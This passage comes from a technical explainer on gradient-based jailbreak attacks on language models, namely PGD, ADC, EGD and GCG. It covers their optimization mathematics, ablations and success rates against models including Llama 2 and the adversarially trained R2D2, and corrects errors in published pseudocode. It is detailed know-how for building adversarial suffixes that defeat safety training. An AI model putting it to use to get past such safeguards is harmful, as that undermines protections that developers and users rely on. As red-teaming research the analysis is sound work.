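Hu and colleagues blame the softmax for another weakness, and avoid it in their own attack, ADC, by optimizing the weights directly. To see the problem, leave out the noise and set the temperature to 1. Let $w_k$ be the score of token $k$, $z_k$ its weight, and $g_k$ the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_k} = z_i\,(\delta_{ik} - z_k)$$

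where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $g_i$ and summing over all tokens gives the gradient for the score:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i g_i z_i (\delta_{ik} - z_k) = z_k\Big(g_k - \sum_i z_i g_i\Big)$$

The bracket compares token $k$ with the current mixture and is negative if more weight on $k$ would lower the loss. The factor $z_k$ shrinks this signal for any token with little weight. If a good token's weight has fallen close to zero, it will barely change, and Hu and colleagues argue that the search then gets stuck in a local minimum.

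With a large vocabulary, every gradient is tiny at the start, because 32,000 tokens with equal weights have only about 0.00003 each. *ShortListing Model* (2025) describes the same problem in a text generator that uses a softmax. Reinforcement learning often uses a softmax to turn scores into action probabilities, and according to *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization* (2024), the effects are known there as the "softmax gravity well" (sensitivity to the starting point) and "softmax damping" (slow convergence).

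Mei and Osband (2026) derive the same formula for that setting in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Ordinary gradient ascent first moves toward a suboptimal corner and takes over 7,000 iterations to escape. For problems of this kind, it has been proved to always reach the best action eventually. The softmax therefore creates nearly flat regions, for which "local minimum" is not quite the right term, but an attack limited to a few thousand steps may not get across them.

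How much this matters depends on the optimizer. Suppose token A has a weight of 0.999 and token B has 0.001, and the slopes are 0 for A and −1 for B, so the search should move to B. With a step size of 0.1, B needs very different numbers of steps to draw level with A:

| Update | Steps until B equals A |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient on the softmax scores | about 5,000 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 70 |
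| Adam on the softmax scores | about 30 |
| Gradient on the weights, then projection | 10 |

A step size of 0.1 means something different in each row, so only the gap between the first row and the others is meaningful. In the last row, each step raises B's weight by 0.1, and the projection then subtracts 0.05 from each token's weight so that the weights sum to 1 again. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent size, so the factor $z_k$ largely cancels out.

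GBDA used Adam in both Guo and colleagues' experiments and Zou and colleagues', and the classifier results suggest that Adam helped. Guo and colleagues gave each original token a starting score 12 or 15 points above all the others. In a vocabulary of 32,000, a lead of 12 leaves each of the other tokens with a weight of about 0.000005, yet GBDA replaced words within 100 steps. Small softmax gradients are therefore unlikely to be the main reason GBDA failed on chat models.

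Hu and colleagues' argument fits their own attack, ADC, better. ADC uses momentum, which does not rescale gradients token by token, so a softmax would have slowed it down. They did not test this, as their ablations vary the sparsity, learning rate and momentum but never bring back the softmax.

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) used the exponentiated gradient in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*. Their update multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta g_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then divides the weights by their sum. This has the same effect as subtracting $\eta g_k$ from a softmax score, without the factor $z_k$. The attack jailbroke several open models, so a search can work without PGD's projection onto the simplex. This result is consistent with Hu and colleagues' objection to the factor $z_k$, because the update omits it. Biswas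 and colleagues also added Adam and loss terms that favor sparse weights.

Sparsity may be the better reason to avoid a softmax. A softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, and with a large vocabulary the small weights add up. A token whose score is 10 points above each of 31,999 others still has only 41 percent of the weight. PGD's projection, by contrast, can set most weights to exactly zero. The Munich group had already used similar relaxations to attack graph neural networks. Geisler and colleagues credit the choice of relaxation with most of PGD's improvement over GBDA, but PGD drops the softmax, the random noise and the dense mixtures together, so their comparison does not isolate how much each one had weakened GBDA.

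## The projected gradient descent attack, step by step

PGD stores the weights of the relaxed tokens directly and moves them against the gradient, as if they were the pixels of an image. Two projections then pull the weights back toward real tokens. For a suffix of $L$ positions and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the weights form a table $\tilde{X}$ with $L$ rows and $V$ columns, where each row is one relaxed token. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, the table holds 640,000 numbers.

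Some researchers also use the name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) for attacks on free embeddings. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing the robustness of language models, includes both kinds of attack and calls the embedding version "PGD" and the relaxed-token version "PGD-Discrete".

### The loop

Geisler and colleagues repeat these steps for as long as the budget allows:

1. Compute the gradient. One forward and one backward pass on the relaxed prompt give the slope of the affirmative loss for every weight.
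2. Update the weights. The optimizer Adam moves each weight against its slope.
3. Project onto the simplex. Replace each row with the nearest set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1.
4. Project the entropy. If a row still spreads its weight too widely, concentrate it on fewer tokens.
5. Discretize. Take the token with the largest weight at each position.
6. Test the real prompt. Another forward pass gives the loss of the discretized prompt.
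7. Remember the best. If this loss is the lowest so far, store the prompt.

At the end, the attack returns the stored prompt, which is often not the latest one. Steps 5 to 7 only monitor the search, because the next gradient is computed at the relaxed weights from step 4. PEZ instead computes every gradient at rounded tokens. Step 5 also converts the chosen tokens to text and back, so that the loss is measured on a prompt the tokenizer can produce.

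In their 2024 comparison, Geisler and colleagues started PGD from random weights, which place each row in the interior of the simplex. They later started from exclamation marks, which place each row at a corner. For examples on Gemma 7B they used 20 exclamation marks, as GCG does, and in their REINFORCE experiments they put 25 before the request and 25 after it.

### Gradient and update

Before each update, the attack limits the gradient at each position to a length (L2 norm) of at most 20. For example, it multiplies a gradient of length 50 by 0.4, which keeps its direction.

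Geisler and colleagues clip the gradient to protect Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $\hat{m}$ of the slope and a running average $\hat{v}$ of its square, and changes the weight by

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the slope stays the same from step to step, the fraction is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about $\alpha$ however steep the slope is. A single enormous gradient would stay in both averages and distort many later steps.

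With the learning rate of 0.11 from the REINFORCE experiments, a weight needs about nine steps to go from 0 to 1. Image PGD also takes steps of a fixed size, because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

### Projection onto the simplex

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and an update leaves one position with the values (0.9, 0.5, −0.1). These are not valid weights, because they sum to 1.3 and one of them is negative. The simplex projection finds the nearest valid point:

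$$\Pi_{\text{simplex}}(s) = \arg\min_{p}\; \lVert p - s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i = 1,\;\; p_i \ge 0$$

The solution subtracts the same threshold $\psi$ from every value and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_i = \max(s_i - \psi,\, 0)$$

The threshold is the same for all tokens because lowering positive weights by different amounts would not give the nearest point. If a solution lowered one positive weight by 0.3 and another by 0.1, the squared changes would add up to 0.10. Lowering both by 0.2 would give the same total weight, but the squared changes would add up to only 0.08. This argument does not apply to weights that have already reached zero, because weights on the simplex cannot be negative.

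The remaining task is to find the threshold that makes the weights sum to 1. The method, which Duchi and colleagues published in 2008, sorts the values from largest to smallest as $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_V$. It then counts how many of them will stay positive and computes the threshold from those:

$$\rho = \#\Big\{ i : \mu_i - \frac{1}{i}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mu_j - 1\Big) > 0 \Big\}, \qquad \psi = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{\rho}\mu_j - 1\Big)$$

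For (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), the calculation goes as follows:

| Values kept | Their sum | Threshold | Smallest kept value minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 1) / 1 = −0.1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | (1.4 − 1) / 2 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | (1.3 − 1) / 3 = 0.1 | −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2 |

The last column is positive in the rows for one and two values but not in the row for three. So $\rho$ is 2, the threshold is 0.2, and the projection returns (0.7, 0.3, 0).

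The pseudocode in the 2024 paper misplaces the bracket in the formula for $\psi$, so that 1 is subtracted after the division by $\rho$ instead of before. In the example, the threshold would then be 1.4 / 2 − 1 = −0.3 and the result (1.2, 0.8, 0.2), which sums to 2.2 instead of 1. Geisler and colleagues print the correct formula in their 2025 paper.

The projection sets every value at or below the threshold to exactly zero, whereas a softmax of the same three values would leave them all positive, at (0.49, 0.33, 0.18). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, PGD can therefore discard thousands of tokens in one step.

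A token's weight can also rise again from zero, because the backward pass gives a slope for every token, including those with no weight. Suppose the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the slopes push the third weight up and the other two down. An Adam step of 0.11 leads to (0.59, 0.19, 0.11), which the projection turns into roughly (0.63, 0.23, 0.15).

Because it involves sorting, each projection takes time proportional to $V \log V$, much less than a pass through a model with billions of parameters.

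### The entropy projection

The point (0.7, 0.3, 0) is still a mixture, so it can have a relaxation gap. The second projection limits how far a row may spread its weight. Geisler and colleagues measure the spread with the Tsallis entropy,

$$S_q(p) = \frac{1}{q-1}\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^q\Big)$$

and set $q = 2$, which gives the Gini index:

$$S_2(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The Gini index is the chance that two tokens drawn independently, using the weights as probabilities, are different. It is 0 for a one-hot vector and $1 - 1/n$ for $n$ tokens with equal weights. For (0.7, 0.3, 0), it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42.

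The Gini index has a convenient geometry. Let $n$ be the number of tokens with a positive weight, and let $c$ be the even mixture of those tokens, with $1/n$ for each of them and 0 elsewhere. Because the weights sum to 1, the squared distance from $c$ is

$$\lVert p - c\rVert^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i p_i + \frac{1}{n} = \sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{n} = 1 - S_2(p) - \frac{1}{n}$$

All mixtures of these tokens with the same Gini index $S$ therefore lie at the same distance from the center, on a sphere of radius

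$$R = \sqrt{1 - S - \frac{1}{n}}$$

The even mixture sits at the center and the one-hot vectors lie farthest out, so lowering the entropy means moving outward. The projection keeps the direction from the center and changes the distance to $R$:

$$p' = c + \frac{R}{\lVert p - c\rVert}\,(p - c)$$

Suppose the target Gini index for (0.7, 0.3, 0) is 0.32. Two tokens have positive weights, so the center is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and $R = \sqrt{1 - 0.32 - 0.5} = \sqrt{0.18} \approx 0.424$. The point is 0.283 from the center, so its difference from the center has to grow by a factor of 1.5, from (0.2, −0.2, 0) to (0.3, −0.3, 0). This gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), whose Gini index is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32.

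With more tokens, moving outward can leave the simplex. From (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with the same target, the formula gives about (0.774, 0.278, −0.053). Projecting back onto the simplex gives (0.748, 0.252, 0), whose Gini index of 0.377 is still above the target. A second entropy projection, over the two remaining tokens, gives (0.8, 0.2, 0), which meets the target of 0.32. Geisler and colleagues accept that a single application may miss the target, since the loop applies the projection at every step. More sophisticated procedures gave them no better results.

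The example also shows that this projection sets additional weights to zero. Moving away from the center lowers every weight below the average of $1/n$, and the lowest ones reach zero.

### A reversed comparison in the pseudocode

The projection should leave a row unchanged if its entropy is already at or below the target, that is, if its distance from the center is at least $R$. The pseudocode in both papers reverses this condition and returns the row unchanged if $R$ is at least the distance.

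In the example, $R$ is 0.424 and (0.7, 0.3, 0) lies 0.283 from the center, so the printed rule would leave the row unchanged even though its entropy is too high. The rule would instead move a row such as (0.9, 0.1, 0), whose Gini index of 0.18 is already below the target, back to (0.8, 0.2, 0). The printed rule therefore enforces a minimum entropy instead of a maximum, and pushes nearly one-hot rows back toward mixtures of tokens.

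This is almost certainly a mistake in the pseudocode. Geisler and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that the projection keeps the weights close to one-hot vectors. The rest of the procedure also makes sense only for outward moves. It ends with another simplex projection, which would be unnecessary after an inward move because a point moving toward the center cannot leave the simplex. An inward move also always reaches the target exactly, so there would be no reason to warn that the target may be missed.

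Implementations based on the paper can repeat the error. *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs*, a set of notes on an independent implementation, describes the projection as acting on rows close to uniform, but its code uses the printed comparison. The code also sets $R$ to zero when the expression under the root is negative. For a row with two nonzero entries, this happens whenever the target Gini index is above 0.5, the highest value such a row can have. The code then changes (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), when it should leave the row unchanged.

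Even so, in one run described in the notes, the average entropy fell and the final tokens were close to one-hot. The entropy projection in that code can only raise entropy, so the gradient and the simplex projection must have concentrated the weights. Another early implementation, from the security company dreadnode, came with a warning to be careful because the authors had not yet released any code.

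A correct implementation reverses the comparison and returns the row unchanged when the expression under the root is negative.

### Adding and removing tokens smoothly

The best suffix may use fewer positions than the attacker has set aside. GCG keeps the suffix length fixed, but Geisler and colleagues let PGD adjust it by giving each position $i$ a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully present and 0 means absent.

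These numbers act on the model's attention layers, in which each position gathers information from earlier ones. For positions $i$ and $j$, the model computes a score $a_{ij}$, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to 1. Language models already add a mask to these scores, which is minus infinity for later positions and so reduces their shares to zero. PGD adds a further mask, $\log(m_i m_j)$. The share that position $i$ gives to position $j$ becomes

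$$\frac{\exp(a_{ij} + \log m_i + \log m_j)}{\sum_k \exp(a_{ik} + \log m_i + \log m_k)} = \frac{m_j \exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_k m_k \exp(a_{ik})}$$

The factor $m_i$ appears in every term and cancels, as long as it is not zero. Each position's share of the attention therefore shrinks as its own $m_j$ decreases. If two positions have equal scores and their values of $m$ are 1 and 0.5, they receive two thirds and one third of the attention. As the smaller value falls to 0, the shares approach 1 and 0, and the rest of the model computes its output as if the second token were missing.

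Because this happens gradually, the loss has a gradient with respect to each $m_i$. The attack also updates each $m_i$ by gradient steps and clips it to between 0 and 1, which is itself a projection. It then scales the strength of the entropy projection at each position by $m_i$.

Geisler and colleagues expect flexible length to help most when a suffix must resemble ordinary text. They switched it off for the REINFORCE experiments because the mask requires changes to each model's code.

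### Schedules, restarts and borrowed suffixes

The learning rate and the strength of the entropy projection follow the same schedule. Both rise linearly over the first 100 steps. They then fall along half a cosine wave for 60 steps, jump back to their peak and fall again, a pattern called cosine annealing with warm restarts. Large updates let the search leave its current region before smaller ones let it settle.

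Geisler and colleagues give 0.325 as the learning rate at the end of each cycle, which is higher than the base rate of 0.11. The number is probably a multiplier for the base rate, which would lower the rate from 0.11 to about 0.036. *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs* instead uses 0.325 as the learning rate itself, about three times the base rate.

The entropy projection also depends on the relaxation gap. Geisler and colleagues conjecture that the projection is unnecessary if the relaxed prompt's loss is similar to or lower than that of its discretized version, because the attack already works on real tokens. But a lower relaxed loss is the problem the projection should correct, so they probably meant a lower discrete loss. They describe the adjustment only in words, so anyone reimplementing the attack has to choose a formula.

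A projection that was always at full strength could stall the search. Suppose a row has weight on two tokens, the target stays at 0.32, and Adam moves each weight by 0.11 per step. From (0.8, 0.2), a step toward the second token leads to (0.69, 0.31), and the projection returns the row to (0.8, 0.2). This repeats at every step, so the second token never takes the lead, however strong the gradient toward it. It could do so only if the target were above about 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two tokens. Periods of weaker projection can allow such a token to take the lead.

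If 100 steps pass without a better discrete prompt, the attack discards the current weights. Half the time it restarts from the best prompt it has found for this request. Otherwise it restarts with a suffix from another request in the same batch. Both restarts use one-hot vectors, so the relaxation gap is initially zero.

The attack chooses the lender at random but favors suffixes that work well for their own requests. It borrows from request $k$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-\ell_k / 0.25)$, where $\ell_k$ is the loss of that request's best prompt. If three possible lenders have losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent.

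Borrowing helps only if a suffix that works for one request is a good start for another. I-GCG's results with such starting suffixes suggest that it often is. But borrowing also means that the result for one request can depend on the other requests in the batch, and it doesn't help someone who attacks a single request.

### Many prompts instead of many swaps

GCG and PGD both use the gradient with respect to one-hot vectors, but they use the GPU in different ways. GCG fills it with hundreds of variants of one prompt and keeps the best. PGD makes a single update to each prompt and fills the GPU with many different prompts. Geisler and colleagues compare the two designs in their 2025 paper:

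| | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one step | Exactly one token | Every weight, but perhaps no token |
| Source of the change | Random draw from a shortlist of swaps | Gradient step without added randomness |
| What runs in parallel | Variants of one prompt | Different prompts |
| Steps in the 2025 experiments | 500 | 5,000 |

By Hu and colleagues' count, a PGD step takes 3 passes per prompt, while a GCG step takes 514. PGD uses the saved compute to take more steps, but it measures the loss on the discrete prompt only after each update.

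PGD needs to attack many prompts at once to be efficient, because a single prompt would leave most of the GPU idle. In the 2024 experiments, Geisler and colleagues attacked 25 requests at once on an A100 with 40 GB of memory and divided the total time by 25. In the REINFORCE experiments, they would have used 30 to 50 requests, but memory limited them to 17 on GPUs with 80 GB. The relaxed prompts take up little of that memory. At 32 bits per number, the 640,000 weights of a suffix take up 2.6 MB, or 7.7 MB with Adam's two averages, compared with about 14 GB for a model of 7 billion parameters at half precision.

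This design suits a developer who wants to test a model on a long list of requests. It is much less useful to someone who wants a jailbreak for a single request, while GCG can use most of a GPU even for one request.

### Where the search stalls

A PGD step may leave the discrete prompt unchanged, whereas each GCG step changes a token. After a restart, for example, each position has all its weight on one token. If a single other token gains 0.11 per step while the current token loses as much, the other token has the larger weight only after the fifth step. At a learning rate of 0.036, this takes 14 steps. Until then, unless another position changes, step 6 of the loop tests the same prompt each time.

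When tokens change, the new prompt may be worse. PGD updates all positions at once, using gradients computed at a mixture of tokens, so several tokens may switch in the same step without PGD first testing the combination. Its only protection against a bad switch is that it stores the best prompt found so far.

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that PGD can go through many iterations before it finds a better prompt. *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs* plots the same pattern. The relaxed loss drifts noisily downward, while the best discrete loss stays flat for long periods and then drops.

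The search reduces the number of tokens with a positive weight at each position of the suffix. On Falcon 7B Instruct, Geisler and colleagues found that the average fell from about 65,000, the entire vocabulary, to about 10. These figures come from one example request and may not be typical.

Ten tokens at each of 20 positions still allow $10^{20}$ suffixes, far too many to test. The number of tokens with nonzero weight also doesn't show how close a position is to a single token. If ten tokens have equal weights, the Gini index is 0.9, and choosing the one with the largest weight is almost arbitrary. If one token has 99 percent of the weight and nine others share the rest, the index is about 0.02, and choosing the largest does little harm.

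### How much the additions contribute

Geisler and colleagues tested the flexible length and the entropy projection on Vicuna 1.3 7B, the model on which they had also tuned the attack. They report the mean cross-entropy of the target opening with its standard error, which indicates how much the mean would vary if they repeated the experiment with other requests. By their definition, the cross-entropy is a sum over the opening's tokens, so it converts directly into a typical probability of the opening:

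| Flexible length | Entropy projection | Mean cross-entropy | Probability of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.092 ± 0.014 | 91.2% |
| Yes | No | 0.085 ± 0.010 | 91.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.078 ± 0.009 | 92.5% |

The means improve with each addition, but the differences are smaller than their uncertainty. Between the first row and the last, the cross-entropy falls by 0.014. If the rows were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

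$$\sqrt{0.014^2 + 0.009^2} \approx 0.017$$

so the improvement is less than one standard error. The single additions, at 0.007 each, are only about half a standard error. To make a true difference of 0.014 stand out at two standard errors, Geisler and colleagues would have needed about six times as many requests.

If they attacked the same requests in all three rows, comparing the results request by request could be more precise, since some requests are hard for every version. That would require the standard error of the per-request differences, which they do not report. They conclude cautiously that the additions "can help further improve the results".

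Without either addition, PGD already made the opening about 91 percent likely on Vicuna, where GBDA barely achieved a meaningful probability. Nearly all of the attack's strength on Vicuna therefore comes from Adam on the weights, the simplex projection, and the restarts and borrowed suffixes that all three rows presumably share. Vicuna is an easy target that leaves little room for improvement, so the additions might matter more on a model with stronger safety training.

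The table has no row for the entropy projection with a fixed length, the version Geisler and colleagues used in the REINFORCE experiments. If their code contained the comparison as printed, the last row shows the effect of a minimum entropy, not a maximum.

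## Other ways to bring a relaxed prompt back to real tokens

PGD uses its entropy projection to keep relaxed tokens close to real ones. Biswas and colleagues tried the projection and found that the error from the relaxation was still large. If they followed the comparison printed in the pseudocode, the projection would have spread the weights instead of concentrating them, which could explain the result. Their attack, exponentiated gradient descent (EGD), adds penalty terms to the loss. ADC, the attack by Hu and colleagues, limits how many tokens a position may hold. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) optimizes embeddings instead of weights over the vocabulary, and pulls them toward the average token embedding.

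### ADC: fewer errors, fewer tokens

At each step, ADC counts how many tokens of the target opening the model mispredicts, meaning that some other token is more probable at that point. The limit on the number of tokens per position is

$$S = \exp(\text{number of mispredicted tokens})$$

While the model still predicts many tokens of the opening incorrectly, the search can use dense mixtures of tokens. Once the model predicts the whole opening correctly, each position has to hold a single token.

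$S$ is usually not a whole number, so some positions keep one token more than others. With $n$ positions, ADC picks $(S - \lfloor S \rfloor)\,n$ of them at random, rounded to a whole number, and lets these keep $\lfloor S \rfloor + 1$ tokens. The others keep $\lfloor S \rfloor$. One error gives $S$ = 2.718, and 0.718 × 20 is about 14.4, so 14 of 20 positions keep three tokens and 6 keep two. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens:

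| Errors | $S$ | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 59,874 | All 32,000 at every position |
| 5 | 148.4 | 149 at 8 positions, 148 at 12 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3 at 14 positions, 2 at 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 at every position |

If an error reappears after every position has become one-hot, the limit $S$ returns to 2.72 and positions can hold mixtures of tokens again.

To apply the limit, ADC keeps the largest values at each position, sets any negative ones to zero and divides by the sum. For the values (0.9, 0.5, −0.1) and a limit of two tokens, this gives about (0.64, 0.36, 0), while PGD's simplex projection gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). ADC's result is not the nearest valid point. Hu and colleagues chose this shortcut because the nearest point with at most $S$ tokens may be hard to compute and may not be unique.

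In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Hu and colleagues set $S$ to the average of $1/p$ over the tokens of the opening, where $p$ is the probability of each token. In the earlier example of a four-token opening, the first token has a probability of only 0.001 and the others have at least 0.8. The old rule gives $S \approx 251$, so one improbable token keeps the whole suffix in dense mixtures. Under the published rule, the opening has one error and $S$ is 2.72. On the same 520 requests to Llama 2 7B, ADC's success rate rose from 77.7 percent in the first version to 96.2 percent in the published one. The two versions otherwise describe the same algorithm, so the new rule probably explains most of the increase. The published paper still uses $S$ = 1.2 to illustrate fractional limits, a value that only the old rule can produce.

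Hu and colleagues also tested fixed limits:

| Tokens per position | Success on Vicuna 7B | Success on Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

ADC computes every gradient at real tokens when the limit is one, much as PEZ does. With a limit of three, nothing forces the mixtures to become single tokens. This hardly matters on Vicuna because it is so easy to attack, but on Llama 2 the attack fails completely.

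### A learning rate of 10

ADC updates the weights with momentum. In the standard form of that optimizer, the update is

$$v \leftarrow 0.99\,v + g, \qquad x \leftarrow x - 10\,v$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $v$ a running total of past gradients. A gradient's influence on $v$ halves after 69 steps. If a slope stays constant, $v$ grows to 100 times that slope, and each step then moves the weight by 1,000 times the slope.

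Such steps are much larger than the weights, which lie between 0 and 1, but dividing by the sum removes most of the steps' size. Suppose three tokens have weights of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), their entries in $v$ are −0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and the limit is two tokens. A learning rate of 10 leads to (5.2, 3.3, −1.5), which becomes (0.61, 0.39, 0). A learning rate of 100 leads to (50.2, 30.3, −19.5), which becomes (0.62, 0.38, 0). In both cases, the old weights have almost no effect on the new ones.

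This probably explains two results on Llama 2. First, the success rate changed little at learning rates from 1 to 100. It was 95.0 percent at 1 and 96.2 percent at both 10 and 100, compared with 83.8 percent at 0.1. Second, it fell to 4.0 percent without momentum. If each step nearly overwrites the weights, only $v$ carries information from earlier steps. Hu and colleagues give a compatible explanation, that the gradient at a single point helps little under the sparsity limit. The running total also covers tokens whose weight is zero, so these can return, which is why Hu and colleagues preferred direct weights to a softmax.

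### Sixteen starts and a handover to GCG

ADC runs 16 searches for the same request, each from different random weights, and stops when one of them finds a jailbreak. The starting weights are dense, meaning they are spread across the whole vocabulary, so with 32,000 tokens even the largest is about 0.001. If each start had an independent 20 percent chance of success, at least one of the 16 would succeed 97 percent of the time. Real starts are less independent, because a hard request is hard for all of them. Running the 16 searches as one batch also keeps the GPU busy even when there is only one request. PGD could use several random starts in the same way, but Geisler and colleagues filled their batches with different requests.

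Each start takes up to 5,000 steps of 3 passes, so all 16 starts take up to 240,000 passes, slightly fewer than a full GCG run. Hu and colleagues report that GCG takes 2.57 million passes, but the correct total for their settings is a tenth of that.

ADC makes slow progress once the loss is low, because its learning rate stays large. Hu and colleagues therefore built a combined attack, ADC+, which runs only 8 starts and, if none succeeds, passes the best suffix to GCG for 100 steps. The maximum is 8 × 15,000 + 100 × 514 = 171,400 passes, or 67 percent of a full GCG run. They compared the three attacks on 520 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues had introduced with GCG. The table gives success rates and average times per request on an A100:

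| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.8%, 20.6 min | 96.2%, 11.1 min | 96.5%, 8.2 min |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.4%, 3.0 min | 99.8%, 2.3 min | 99.8%, 1.6 min |
| Zephyr 7B | 98.1%, 13.2 min | 99.8%, 7.9 min | 98.8%, 6.1 min |

Hu and colleagues' claim of two-thirds of GCG's computation and half its time therefore applies to ADC+, not plain ADC. The two-thirds figure is also a ceiling, since both attacks usually stop early. The measured times range from 40 to 53 percent of GCG's.

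The handover to single-token swaps matters more when the model must write one exact harmful sentence. On Llama 2, plain ADC succeeded on 32.6 percent of 574 such sentences, GCG on 41.3 percent, and ADC+ on 75.4 percent. The relaxed search seems to find a promising suffix quickly, and testing single-token swaps then lowers the loss further. Plain ADC already beat GCG on the other two models, by 99.0 to 90.6 percent on Vicuna and 92.9 to 52.4 percent on Zephyr.

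On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, ADC+ had a success rate of 92 percent against Llama 2 7B and 56.5 percent against Llama 2 13B. Its success rates against five Vicuna, Qwen and Zephyr models were between 96.7 and 100 percent.

The eighth model was R2D2, a version of Zephyr that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to resist token-level attacks. GCG never succeeded against it, while ADC+ succeeded on 26.5 percent of requests, down from 35 percent in the paper's first version. The introduction attributes this result to ADC, but the table reports it for ADC+. Since GCG alone failed, the relaxed stage probably accounts for most of ADC+'s success, and part of R2D2's apparent robustness was specific to GCG. TAP, an attack that uses a second language model to write prompts in ordinary language, succeeded on 76.5 percent of requests.

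### EGD: multiplying the weights

PGD adds to and subtracts from the weights, so a step can leave the simplex. EGD multiplies them:

$$x_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{x_k \exp(-\eta\, g_k)}{\sum_j x_j \exp(-\eta\, g_j)}$$

Here $x_k$ is the weight of token $k$, $g_k$ its slope and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the slopes (0.693, 0, −0.693) and the step size 1. The exponential factors are then ½, 1 and 2, and multiplying the weights by them gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Dividing by the sum, 0.8, gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The weights stay positive because the factors are positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. An ordinary gradient step would give (−0.093, 0.3, 0.793), which PGD would have to project because the first weight is negative.

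Biswas and colleagues call the division by the sum a Bregman projection, so EGD does not avoid projections entirely. The division gives the nearest point on the simplex if distance means the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PGD uses Euclidean distance and has to sort the values to find its threshold.

They also prove that EGD converges to a critical point of the loss if the step size is small enough and the loss is smooth. The proof does not cover the version in their experiments, which adds Adam. Reaching a critical point of the relaxed loss also does not guarantee a good real prompt. In the earlier example with two tokens and a squared loss, the half-and-half mixture is a critical point, but each token alone has a loss of 1.

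### Can a token recover from near zero?

EGD's multiplicative update has a problem similar to the one Hu and colleagues saw in the softmax. Multiplying can't change a weight of exactly zero, whatever the gradient, whereas PGD can add to it. EGD starts from random positive weights and in theory never reaches zero, but computers round very small numbers. If an implementation stored the weights in 16-bit half precision, any weight below about 0.00000003 would round to zero and stay there.

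Above that point, tokens recover slowly but do not get stuck. Suppose a token has a weight of one in a million and a slope of −1, the leading token has a slope of 0, and the step size is 0.1. EGD needs $\ln(10^6)/0.1 \approx 138$ steps to make their weights equal, while plain gradient descent on softmax scores would need about 5 million.

EGD takes about as long to restore a token as it took to suppress it. With Adam and the step size of 0.1 that Biswas and colleagues used, the ratio between two tokens' weights can change by a factor of up to about 1.2 per step. If one token gains at that rate for 100 steps, reversing the change takes another 100. In PGD, the suppressed token's weight stops at zero. Once Adam's averages reverse, that token could overtake the one with the largest weight in about five steps at a learning rate of 0.11. EGD's runs last only a few hundred steps, which leaves little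 time for such reversals.

### Two penalties that pull in opposite directions

EGD discretizes the prompt at every step and stores the one with the lowest loss, as PGD does. To bring the mixtures closer to real tokens, Biswas and colleagues change the loss $F$ to

$$F(X) - \tau H(X) - \tau \sum_i \log \max_j X_{ij}$$

leaving out constants. $H$ is the entropy of the weights, which is higher for more even mixtures. The last part is the KL term, which compares each mixture with its discretized version. It is zero for a real token and grows as the largest weight shrinks. The strength $\tau$ rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 during the run.

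The KL term favors real tokens, but subtracting the entropy favors more even mixtures. For the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the entropy is 0.64 and the KL term is 0.22, so together they contribute −0.42τ. For a real token they contribute 0, which is worse. With 32,000 tokens, the sum of the two terms is lowest when one token has about 12 percent of the weight and the others share the rest evenly. If the entropy term had the opposite sign, both terms would favor real tokens.

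In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, a longer version of the work, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) describe the entropy term as encouraging smoother distributions in one place and sparsity in another. They tested both terms together on 50 requests to Llama 2. The average largest weight at each position rose markedly with the terms and stayed lower without them. Even as printed, the formula could raise the largest weight from its tiny starting value, though not to 1, and their code may use the opposite sign. They never tested the terms separately, so the entropy term may have contributed nothing or even done harm.

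### Regularized relaxation: rounding once, at the end

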